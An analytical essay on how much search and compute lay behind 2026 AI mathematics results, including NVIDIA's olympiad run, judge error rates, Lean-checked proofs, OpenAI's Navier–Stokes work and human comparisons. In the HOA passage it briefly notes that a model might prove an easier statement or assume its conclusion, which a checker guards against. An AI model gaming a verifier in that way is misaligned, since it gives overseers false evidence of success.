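The system therefore used more than two-thirds of its tokens on work that didn't affect the result. It used about 730 million to finish rounds for problems it had already solved. On Problem 1, for example, it had a correct proof after 5.57 million tokens but generated 218 million before the round ended. It used about 870 million more to look for better proofs of Problems 3 and 6 until the deadline.

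NVIDIA let the search continue after the contest. In the eighth round on Problem 6, after 8 hours and 25 minutes, the system produced a proof that its judges didn't accept, but that they scored higher than the one it had submitted. Independent mathematicians, who didn't have the official marking scheme, gave the new proof 4 points out of 7. Producing it took 610 million tokens and 890 GPU-hours beyond the contest window. By then the system had written more than 1,500 proofs for Problem 6, and the best one it could identify was still incomplete. The result on Problem 3 didn't improve.

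### More attempts, or a second model

Moshkov and colleagues also tested which parts of the design were worth the computing power they used. They used 30 problems, 20 of them newly written, and had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the proofs. One test compared ways to use tokens on first attempts, with the RL version as the only judge choosing among those attempts.

| First attempts per problem | Tokens | Problems with an accepted proof | Score, out of 210 |
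|---|---|---|---|
| 128 by the RL version | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
| 256 by the RL version | 1.59 billion | 14 | 139 |
| 128 by RL and 64 by SFT | 1.55 billion | 15 | 159 |
| 128 by RL and 128 by SFT | 2.36 billion | 18 | 159 |

Doubling the RL version's attempts added four points, while using about the same number of extra tokens on the SFT version added 24. With 128 attempts from each, five problems had accepted proofs only from the SFT version. Doubling the RL version's attempts produced an accepted proof for one of them.

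Repeated attempts add little when most of a model's failures are on a few problems. A model with different training may fail on different problems, so its first few attempts can help more than hundreds of repeats from the first model.

Varying the instructions given to one model doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems with 50 olympiad-level problems and a limit of five hours on one graphics chip. Different strategies were supposed to lead to different errors, so that a majority vote would be right more often. No variation helped in more than 23 experiments with three models. The models' ordinary randomness already made the errors different enough, and the less effective strategies lowered the accuracy of single attempts by more than the added variety could make up for.

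NVIDIA had similar trouble improving its refinement rounds. The rounds themselves helped the original Nemotron model, which, working alone, had accepted proofs for five of the 30 problems after the first round and 23 after the eighth. But more elaborate versions didn't beat the simple one. In a test on 51 problems, sharing lessons between different proofs of the same problem led to 42 accepted proofs, compared with 44 for ordinary refinement. In another test, on 47 problems, combining four dissimilar proofs into a new one led to 22 accepted proofs, the same number as revising one proof at a time.

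A screening step that used less computing power would have lost correct proofs. It used three quick judgments per first draft instead of up to 64, and kept only the 32 best drafts. Moshkov and colleagues took problems that the standard method had solved by refinement and traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. In 44% of cases, the quick screen would have discarded that draft. Human graders found that 13 of the 14 proofs lost this way were fully correct. A draft can look poor to a few judges and still contain the idea that leads to a proof, which is one reason searching for proofs takes so much checking.

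### A panel that rejects most correct proofs

Moshkov and colleagues measured the error rates of different judging rules on 300 proofs from the development problems. They treated a proof as correct if the three outside models gave it full marks.

| Rule for accepting a proof | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, 8 of 8 judgments | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
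| SFT version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT, 16 of 16 (used at the IMO) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The panel used at the olympiad accepted two of about 177 wrong proofs and rejected about 100 of 123 correct ones. NVIDIA chose such a strict rule because the two errors have different consequences. When the panel accepts a wrong proof, the version that wrote it stops, and the search for that problem ends with the round. When it rejects a correct proof, the proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end if it finds nothing better. The strict rule uses more computing, since a search may continue for several rounds after it has found a correct proof.

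The outside models gave less than full marks to two of the 25 proofs the panel accepted, so the low rate of false accepts doesn't mean that 99% of accepted proofs were right. One of the two lost a point for a small formal slip. The other got zero because it relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample disproves its answer. All three versions had approved both proofs in all eight of their judgments, so asking the same models again would probably not have caught the errors. Dang and colleagues had described the same problem in the 2025 loops, where a solver and grader can agree on a wrong proof.

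Similar errors affected the live contest. Nemotron's own judges put its total at roughly 32 points at the deadline, and so did the three outside models when they graded the proofs afterwards. The official score was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where models from four companies gave too much credit to flawed proofs. The error was small, but because it was shared across companies, it weakens any 2026 result that rests only on grades from models, especially one with a lot of partial credit.

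### A 1,500-fold difference in tokens

One Opus 5 attempt at each of the six problems used at most 6 × 256,000 tokens, or about 1.5 million. NVIDIA's run used 2.31 billion, about 1,500 times as many, and scored 12 points fewer. The true ratio is probably higher, because Opus 5 wouldn't have used its full allowance every time.

Some of NVIDIA's total was avoidable, so it may be fairer to count only the 707 million tokens generated before the submitted proofs were ready. That is still about 460 times the most Opus 5 could have used. Even all 24 of Opus 5's solutions together would total at most about 6 million tokens, excluding the attempt that Anthropic had to restart.

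Different models use different amounts of computing per token. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus 5. If each Opus 5 token took ten times as much computing as a Nemotron token, the ratio of 1,500 would fall to 150, which is still large.

The length of individual attempts explains very little of the difference. On NVIDIA's development problems, first attempts averaged about 230,000 tokens, close to the maximum for Opus 5. Nemotron's total is much larger because it wrote hundreds of proofs per problem and had its models judge each one 16 times, whereas Opus 5 made one attempt and submitted it without first having it judged.

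The comparison doesn't show why Opus 5 did better. Its training may have taken far more computing than Nemotron's, but Anthropic hasn't published that figure. NVIDIA also hasn't published Nemotron's success rate on single attempts at the six problems. Nemotron may have solved Problem 1 in a large share of its first attempts, in which case most of that search was unnecessary.

### A gold medal for 12 cents?

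Others soon ran commercial models on the same problems. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, the maker of a coding agent, describes a test of eight models that could only think and submit a solution. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements.

| Model | Best score, out of 42 | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
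| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, so these aren't single-attempt scores. It repeated runs partly because its software had faults that it fixed along the way. This is best-of-n with the final grades as the verifier, which nobody could do in a real contest. The price covers only the best run, and Cline doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't work out the full cost.

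The 12-cent gold medal is also doubtful because nine of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 30 points were partial credit on Problems 2, 3 and 6. It got full marks on Problems 1, 4 and 5. If the graders were two points too generous, as they were with Nemotron, the model would miss the gold threshold of 29. The safer conclusion is that the model can solve three olympiad problems for a few cents. The median human contestant, with 16 points, got full marks on only two.

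### What extra rounds add to stronger models

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful comparison. It comes from SignalPilot Labs, which develops the AutoFyn agent system. Five models attempted the six problems, first in the coding agent that each model's developer provides and then in AutoFyn. A proof got 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if any essential step was missing. A different model from the one that wrote the proof audited the grades, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. For the three weaker models, the scores are averages over three runs.

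| Model | Developer's coding agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

AutoFyn works in rounds, in which copies of the model explore approaches, plan, write proofs and review them. Each round starts with a fresh session that reads only a written record of earlier progress, so old mistakes and clutter don't build up. AutoFyn also tries to refute the proofs by searching small cases for counterexamples and checking the algebra with software. A counterexample shows that a step is wrong, but a proof that passes these tests may still contain errors.

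The extra rounds helped the weakest model most and the strongest hardly at all, largely because the strongest had no points left to gain. Problem 3 also limited the gains, since the three weaker models never solved it in 18 runs, nine with each kind of software. Opus 4.8 averaged 34.7 in AutoFyn, almost all the points available on the other five problems. Hasan and colleagues point out that the two setups also differ in running time, tools and access to other material, so the gains can't all be credited to repeated checking.

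The two tests gave similar scores to the models they both covered. GLM 5.2 scored 21 in Cline's test and 20.7 in its developer's agent, and Fable 5 scored 41 and 42 respectively. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore get all or nearly all of the points without an elaborate search, though the developers' agents let a model revise its work in a way that Anthropic's test of Opus 5 did not.

### Proofs that a computer checked

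A proof checker avoids the problem that human and AI graders can both be too generous. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove all six problems in Lean, using formal statements prepared by the company Axiom Math. A problem counted as solved only if Lean accepted the whole proof, with no partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, both solved all six.

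They did so with a loop called HOA. A worker agent writes a proof, and a separate reviewer agent compares it with the original problem. The reviewer can't see the worker's reasoning or edit the proof, which makes it less likely to adopt the worker's assumptions or repair a gap without reporting it. A program called Comparator then checks that the Lean proof establishes exactly the intended statement and uses only permitted axioms, because a model could otherwise prove an easier statement or assume what it was supposed to prove. If any step fails, the worker gets the findings and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of resources.

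The loop probably contributed to Kimi K3's result, since the same model got 35 points in Cline's test even after Cline had picked its best score on each problem. The two tasks differ, though, because HOA requires formal proofs and gives the model Lean's error messages. On the olympiad problems, Kimi K3 with the loop did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in an ordinary coding agent.

### The other official entries

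Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores in the week after the contest. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (known as RedNote in English), scored 42 points. Huawei announced the same result for its system, Celia.

InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu says that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO organisers graded the solutions. InternetUA also reports an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Das gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, the developer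 of Kimi K3, and says all four scored 42.

Neither Chen nor InternetUA gives the number of attempts, the selection rule or the cost for dots-note-3.0 or Celia. Of these three official entries, NVIDIA's had the lowest score but is the only one whose search outsiders can examine in detail. Chen reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three models in its family. That suggests it uses relatively little compute per token, but a light model is also the easiest to run thousands of times.

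## 2026: the search behind solutions to open research problems

An open research problem may take years, and nobody knows in advance whether the statement is true, whereas an olympiad problem has a known solution that a good student can find in a few hours. AI had stopped needing heavy search for contests by autumn 2026, and results from that season suggest that only some research problems still needed it. In September, OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A month later it released 372 mathematical results and said that a single agent, working from a single prompt, had produced almost all of them.

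### Checking a proof when nobody knows the answer

The first research systems of 2026 used the same kind of loop that had worked on olympiad problems. In February, Google DeepMind announced Aletheia, an agent that runs on Gemini Deep Think. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes it as repeatedly thinking, verifying and correcting until its conclusions look reliable. It also searches the web to confirm that the theorems it relies on exist, and uses outside tools for complicated calculations.

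Searching the literature matters more in research than in a contest. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had been solved. The problems were so obscure that few people had realised the solutions were already in the literature. A proof checker would accept an already published proof, because it doesn't test whether a proof is new.

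Human graders scored Aletheia higher than the method Dang and colleagues developed for the advanced set of IMO-ProofBench. But Dang and colleagues note that Aletheia's cost and computing power are unspecified, so nobody can tell from the score how much of the lead came from a larger search.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a survey from November 2026, compares several newer agents to people. It likens Rethlas, which has a generator and a verifier in a loop, to one mathematician with a referee, and Danus to a research group of junior students with an administrator and an outside expert. Danus's agents share a record of verified facts, each linked to the facts it depends on. OSVerify only checks proofs, using one agent to flag possible errors and another to decide whether they are real.

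All of these designs depend on a model's judgment of unfinished work, and Dang and colleagues explain why that judgment gets worse on hard problems. Checking whether each line of a proof follows from the last is easier than finding the proof, but judging how close a failed proof is to success is much harder than checking it, because the grader may not know how to solve the problem either. When the grader finds a gap, it can't tell whether a short argument would fill the gap or the whole approach is hopeless. A good new idea can even lower a proof's score, since it may expose difficulties that the earlier version never reached.

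The result is often what Dang and colleagues call a cognitive plateau, where the solver keeps revising and the grader keeps finding faults, but the grade barely changes. Running many attempts in parallel can help even when the model is strong, because one of them may contain a rare good idea, provided that the grader recognises it.

### First Proof: five out of ten, with help

First Proof, a test held in February 2026, was meant to measure how well AI can do mathematical research. Mathematicians supplied ten questions whose answers they had worked out but never published, so that a model couldn't look them up online. The rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI.

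Unselected proofs did poorly in the organisers' own test. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review.

OpenAI entered an unreleased model after a sprint of about a week. The company first presented six proofs as likely correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one. According to The Stack, OpenAI claimed five in its updated report, and the researchers hadn't kept clear records of the transcripts.

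OpenAI was fairly open about how untidy the process had been:

- It used several versions of the model, taken from different stages of training.
- Researchers sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt.
- For some proofs, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts after experts had commented.
- ChatGPT helped with verification, formatting and style.
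- For some problems, people picked the best of "a few attempts".

The last item alone makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one attempt, the rate suggested by the organisers' two out of ten. With three attempts and a perfect judge, the chance rises to 49%, or about five problems out of ten. Five correct proofs could therefore come from a model that solves half of such problems at the first try, or from this weaker model with experts choosing among its attempts. OpenAI later said it had a technique that would give similar results without human intervention, but it had tested this on only one of the proofs.

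### FrontierMath: one run against every run

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, allows a better comparison between one run and many. For Tier 4, the hardest level, Epoch AI counts the problems that any model has solved in any run. This count, which it calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink", is a kind of coverage, though the attempts come from many different models.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes one run by GPT-5.2 Pro on the tier's 48 problems.

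| | Problems solved, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Best previous run (19%) | 9 |
| All previous runs by all models | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, one run (31%) | 15 |
| All runs, including this one | 17 |

A single run by a better model, GPT-5.2 Pro, therefore solved more problems than all earlier models combined. Most of the problems it solved had been solved before: it got 11 of the 13 that earlier models had solved, but only four of the other 35. If its successes had been spread randomly across all 48 problems, it would have solved about four of the 13. Much of the difficulty thus depends on the problem itself, and repeated attempts would mostly have solved the same ones again.

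OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. The model solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. If OpenAI had inflated the score by training the model on the solutions, one would expect it to have done better on the 28.

The setup around a model can matter as much as the number of attempts. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two sets of scores for an older model, o3-mini, on FrontierMath as a whole. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, using Python. Epoch AI ran the same model in its own software and got 11%. If the two setups weren't labelled, readers could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of more search.

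In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, so Tier 4 scores can no longer show much difference between one run and many.

### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a smooth fluid flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean.

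The search that produced OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof is the best documented of the large searches behind the autumn's results. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained open and on a few other important problems. The effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at once, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents had a proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

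*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's figures for the work. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes. The totals for all the problems were 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages. For comparison, NVIDIA's whole olympiad run used 2.31 billion tokens.

A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each would produce 13 million tokens.

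Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run. Willison calculates that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. Binder estimates the cost of the computation itself at $2.7 million. The two figures are roughly consistent, since a public price normally includes a margin.

The agents exchanged ideas as they worked, so their attempts weren't independent. People also carried ideas between the agents. OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared the researchers' role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). People therefore did part of the selection by deciding which ideas to carry. OpenAI's figures don't show how much difference this human selection made.

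The rumours may have helped too. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Even without such data, a credible rumour that a problem has been solved is a good reason to spend millions on it. Willison says that security flaws are similarly much easier to find once people know that one exists.

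### What more agents add

OpenAI's account doesn't include a result for a single agent working on Navier–Stokes with the same model, so we can't tell from it how much the other 9,999 agents added. Such a comparison exists for a much easier task, BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. A team of ten copies of Claude Opus 5 scored about 3 points higher than the best single agent. The team finished nearly six times as fast as the longest single-agent run, but cost more.

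Most of the benefit there was speed. If all ten copies worked the whole time, the team did about 1.7 times as much work as that single agent and scored slightly higher. A web search divides easily because ten agents can look in ten places, but how well a proof divides probably depends on the proof. The 3-point gain shouldn't be applied to Navier–Stokes, where one rare idea might have decided the outcome. But the number of agents alone isn't enough reason to assume that 10,000 are far more capable than one.

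### October: one agent and one prompt

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results that solve or make progress on open problems. The release is the best evidence that research no longer always needs a large search. Almost all of the results came from a single agent, whereas the Navier–Stokes result came from a swarm, according to a Scientific American report reprinted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

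OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. Binder estimates an average of $110 for nine problems with usable data. If the model used as much computing per token as Binder assumes for Navier–Stokes, that is about 5 million tokens, well within the token range above.

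The Navier–Stokes result took about 24,000 times as much computing as an average result in Binder's sample. That sample has only nine results, and the one that used the most computing used 50 times as much as the one that used the least. Binder also warns that the estimate is highly uncertain, because the laboratories don't release the relevant information and are inconsistent about the rest.

Even the low estimates of 1 to 20 million tokens for one agent are about 4 to 80 times the 256,000 tokens that Opus 5 could write at most in an olympiad attempt. Much of the search may therefore have taken place inside the single attempt, where outsiders can't count it. OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

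Some results needed more computing. The most striking one concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros inside a certain strip lie on its centre line. The model proved that none lies in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in such a band of any fixed width. OpenAI says that this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it required far more than three hours of computing.

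Verification was incomplete when the results came out. Leech and colleagues counted full Lean proofs for 42% of them, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Some results also depend on others. The 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether any procedure can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, uses two other results from the same release, so an error in either would invalidate it too.

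Checking a proof may now cost more than finding it. Binder's estimated cost of writing a proof in Lean averages $940 over 49 problems, more than eight times the average cost of solving one. The ratio is rough because the two averages cover different problems, but it is consistent with the earlier work on olympiad proofs, where judging took much of the computing.

### The Riemann hypothesis, with no budget

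On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, all of which accepted it.

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticizes Alpöge for not saying how much computing the proof took. The proof's length gives a crude lower limit. If a model wrote every line, and a line averages ten tokens, the finished text alone is 170 million tokens. The real total, including failed approaches and rewritten steps, is surely much larger.

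The time taken is better documented. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter from Alpöge with a timeline that runs for 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. The timeline begins with one of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October, so part of the search behind the proof took place at another company, with another model. A full account of the resources used would have to include some share of that work.

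Alpöge says that he came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. Near the end, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument repeats a certain transformation many times, and Claude amazed him by proposing √X repetitions for a sum of length X.

A suggestion like that is hard to attribute to blind repetition. But Alpöge was there to recognise it, and he doesn't say how many of Claude's suggestions he rejected. An expert who reads a model's ideas for six weeks is a very good verifier, and if the expert also chooses the direction, it is almost meaningless to count the model's attempts.

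| | Navier–Stokes | Typical October result | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Up to 10,000 at once | One | Not disclosed |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | 41 days |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | Roughly 1 to 20 million | Not disclosed |
| Estimated cost | $2.7 million to $6.5 million | $100 to $1,000 | Not disclosed |
| Human part | Carrying ideas between teams | Writing the prompt | Choosing the approach and guiding the work |

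### The failures behind a list of successes

All the time and cost figures so far are for problems that an AI system solved. Readers can infer little about the quality of a typical attempt from these successes without knowing how many attempts failed.

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500. The true number may be quite different, and the ten published proofs don't show it. The success rate would be 2% if OpenAI tried 500 problems, but 50% if it tried 20.

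The October figure is firmer. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 results are a success rate of about 9%. The rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%, which suggests that the choice of problems can matter a lot. The 9% overstates the rate of complete solutions, since by OpenAI's own count only 63% of the 372 are complete and another 27% solve special cases.

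OpenAI's three-hour average covers only the results it published, so it leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. If each failed problem took as much computing as each success, the cost per result was nearly 11 times higher, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 on Leech and colleagues' estimate. Failed attempts could have been shorter, if the model gave up early, or longer, if it kept trying until it ran out of time. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI did publish the combined total for all the problems it attempted, which was 300 billion tokens, including 170 billion spent on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

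Trying many problems is a kind of repeated attempt. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of solving each of six famous problems. The chance that it solves at least one is 47%, and any announcement will be about the one it solved. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company "didn't expect it [the AI system] to solve any" of the six Millennium problems. A success that surprised the system's developers is real, but it's poor evidence that the system would solve another equally hard problem.

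It is less obvious what the failures imply about the problems on the list. Assume that the model made one attempt at each of the 4,000, which OpenAI's description suggests but doesn't establish. Let μ be the average success rate over all 4,000 and σ² the variance, a measure of how much the rate differs from problem to problem. One attempt at each will mostly pick out problems with high rates, and the average success rate of the solved ones is

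μ + σ²/μ

If every problem has the same 9.3% chance of being solved, the variance is zero and the formula gives 9.3% for the solved problems too, because only luck separated them from the rest. A second run on those 372 would solve only about 35 of them, but ten attempts at each of the 4,000 problems would solve about 2,500. At the other extreme, the model always solves the same 372 problems and never solves the rest. The formula then gives 100% for the solved problems, and a second run on all 4,000 would solve the same 372 and no others.

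The truth must be somewhere between these two cases, since research problems differ enormously in difficulty. The FrontierMath run, where a new model solved mostly problems that others had already solved, suggests it is closer to the second, although those problems, unlike these, already had known answers. Rerunning the same model with the same prompts on even 50 of the 372 problems would give a direct estimate and cost about $5,000 to $50,000.

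## Comparing humans and machines on equal budgets

In July 2025, after OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and shortly before Google DeepMind did the same, the mathematician Terence Tao published a thought experiment in which the students and problems stay the same and only the exam format changes. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints his full list of changes. Nearly all of them have a rough counterpart among the AI results.

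| Tao's change to the students' exam | AI result with a similar condition |
|---|---|
| Several days per problem, or a machine that speeds up time for the students | AlphaProof in 2024, which took up to three days on some problems |
| The team leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient format | AlphaProof, for which people translated the problems into Lean |
| Calculators, proof assistants, textbooks or internet search | AlphaProof, which worked inside a proof assistant |
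| All six students work on one problem and share their progress | Google's Deep Think in 2025, which combined parallel solutions |
| The leader suggests promising approaches | Huang and Yang's first experiment in 2025, with hints on two problems |
| Every student hands in a solution and the leader submits the best | NVIDIA's Nemotron in 2026, which chose among hundreds of proofs |
| The team withdraws without telling anyone if it has nothing good | Unknown, since nobody hears about such cases |

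Tao wrote that students who might not always reach a bronze medal under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these altered rules, even though they would still write every proof themselves. He said his comments weren't about any single result, and that he wouldn't comment on self-reported scores unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, similarly compared best-of-n in Scientific American to several students who work alone, then meet, pick the strongest solution and submit only that one. Human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed this. Riehl also quoted Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, who said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including how much computing the companies used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce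 the scores.

No formal rules governed AI entries that year, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*. It also mentions a difference related to the last row of the table, which is that a student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post from the week after the contest, called for controlled tests in which an outside arbiter sets the conditions. The 2026 olympiad partly met this call, with a deadline, a ban on human help and official grading, but the conditions reported by InternetUA don't include a limit on computing.

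### What matters to a user

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted Tao's list, agreed that the objections were valid but thought they mattered mainly for comparing one model with another. An AI system can run many copies in parallel when it does real work, so he saw no reason to forbid this in a test. He compared it to a person using many neurons at once. He also argued that 99.99% of high school students would still almost always score zero if they were given nearly all of Tao's changes.

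Mowshowitz is right that a user has no reason to care about contest rules. Someone with a problem to solve cares about the price, the delay and the chance that the answer is right, not whether one copy of a model or a thousand produced it. But companies that keep their budgets secret also leave out the price, so this argument is another reason to disclose budgets. It also holds only if whatever selected the right attempt during the contest is available afterwards, which isn't true for many kinds of work.

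The remark about ordinary students is probably true, but Tao was asking how an AI system compares with olympiad contestants, who can already solve some of the problems and would benefit from more time or more tries. That comparison requires giving both sides the same amount of some resource, and the result depends on the resource chosen.

### Equal attempts

The 2026 olympiad results can show how pooling would have changed a real team's scores. Two members of the US team had perfect scores, which pooling could not improve. The International Mathematical Olympiad lists the other four scores as 39, 37, 26 and 21, an average of 30.75. If these four pooled their work, a group's score would be the sum of its best marks on each problem. The table averages this score over every possible group of each size.

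| Students in the pool | Average pooled score, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.75 |
| 2 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 4 | 39 |

This is a coverage curve for humans, measured in points instead of problems solved. A typical member of the four gains about eight points from pooling. The curve then goes flat at 39, because none of them scored more than 4 points on Problem 3. The best of the four also scored 39 alone, so pooling didn't improve on the group's best member.

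The score of 39 assumes that the group picks its best solution to each problem. If it submitted a randomly chosen member's solution to each problem, the expected score would still be 30.75. Real students would probably come close to 39, since on Problems 2 and 6 two of them had complete proofs and the other two had at most one point. They might score higher by working together. Three of them scored 4 points on Problem 3, and if they had proved different parts, combining those parts could have earned more points than any one solution.

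Human contestants are also chosen through a large search, but that selection happens before anyone sees the contest problems. The United States picks its team through a year of exams, and the AI researcher Nat McAleese, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that about 20 of the country's 17 million high school students, or one in 850,000, are at gold-medal level. Picking a team this way is like a company choosing its strongest model to enter, whereas best-of-n chooses among answers to the contest problems themselves. A country that picks a strong student can expect that student to do well on the next problem too, but picking a good answer doesn't make a system more likely to get the next one right.

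When an AI system is compared with the top human score, the humans benefit from selection, because the top score is picked after the results are known. The best of several hundred contestants was very good and usually also having a good day. An AI system that beats that score in one run has done better than the best of several hundred human attempts. ARC Prize's human score of 100% also benefits from pooling, because it comes from a panel.

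One person's attempts aren't really independent. Students who give up on an approach and start again remember what went wrong, so their retries are more like a refinement loop than parallel sampling. Different people are a closer match for separate samples, but they differ from one another more than two runs of one model do. Moshkov and colleagues found that this kind of difference matters for models, since adding a second version of Nemotron helped much more than doubling the first version's attempts.

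### Equal hours

Giving humans and machines the same amount of time does not limit how much computing the machine can use. Neither does scoring a system as if it had solved problems in the time humans take, as OpenAI did for o3's Codeforces rating.

In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gave agents and human experts the same total number of hours. Agents could split their hours into several tries and keep the best result, so eight hours could be one long try or sixteen half-hour tries. Splitting helps when a task needs one lucky idea that is quick to test, but it hurts when the useful work starts only after an hour of preparation, because every short try ends too early. The total time limits the number of attempts, so search is measured in the same hours as human work.

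The most careful recent comparison, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), also controls the hardware. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each run could use one graphics chip for up to 40 hours and last up to 120 hours in total. The models and experts described their experiments to the same coding agent, which wrote all the code, ran the experiments and reported the results.

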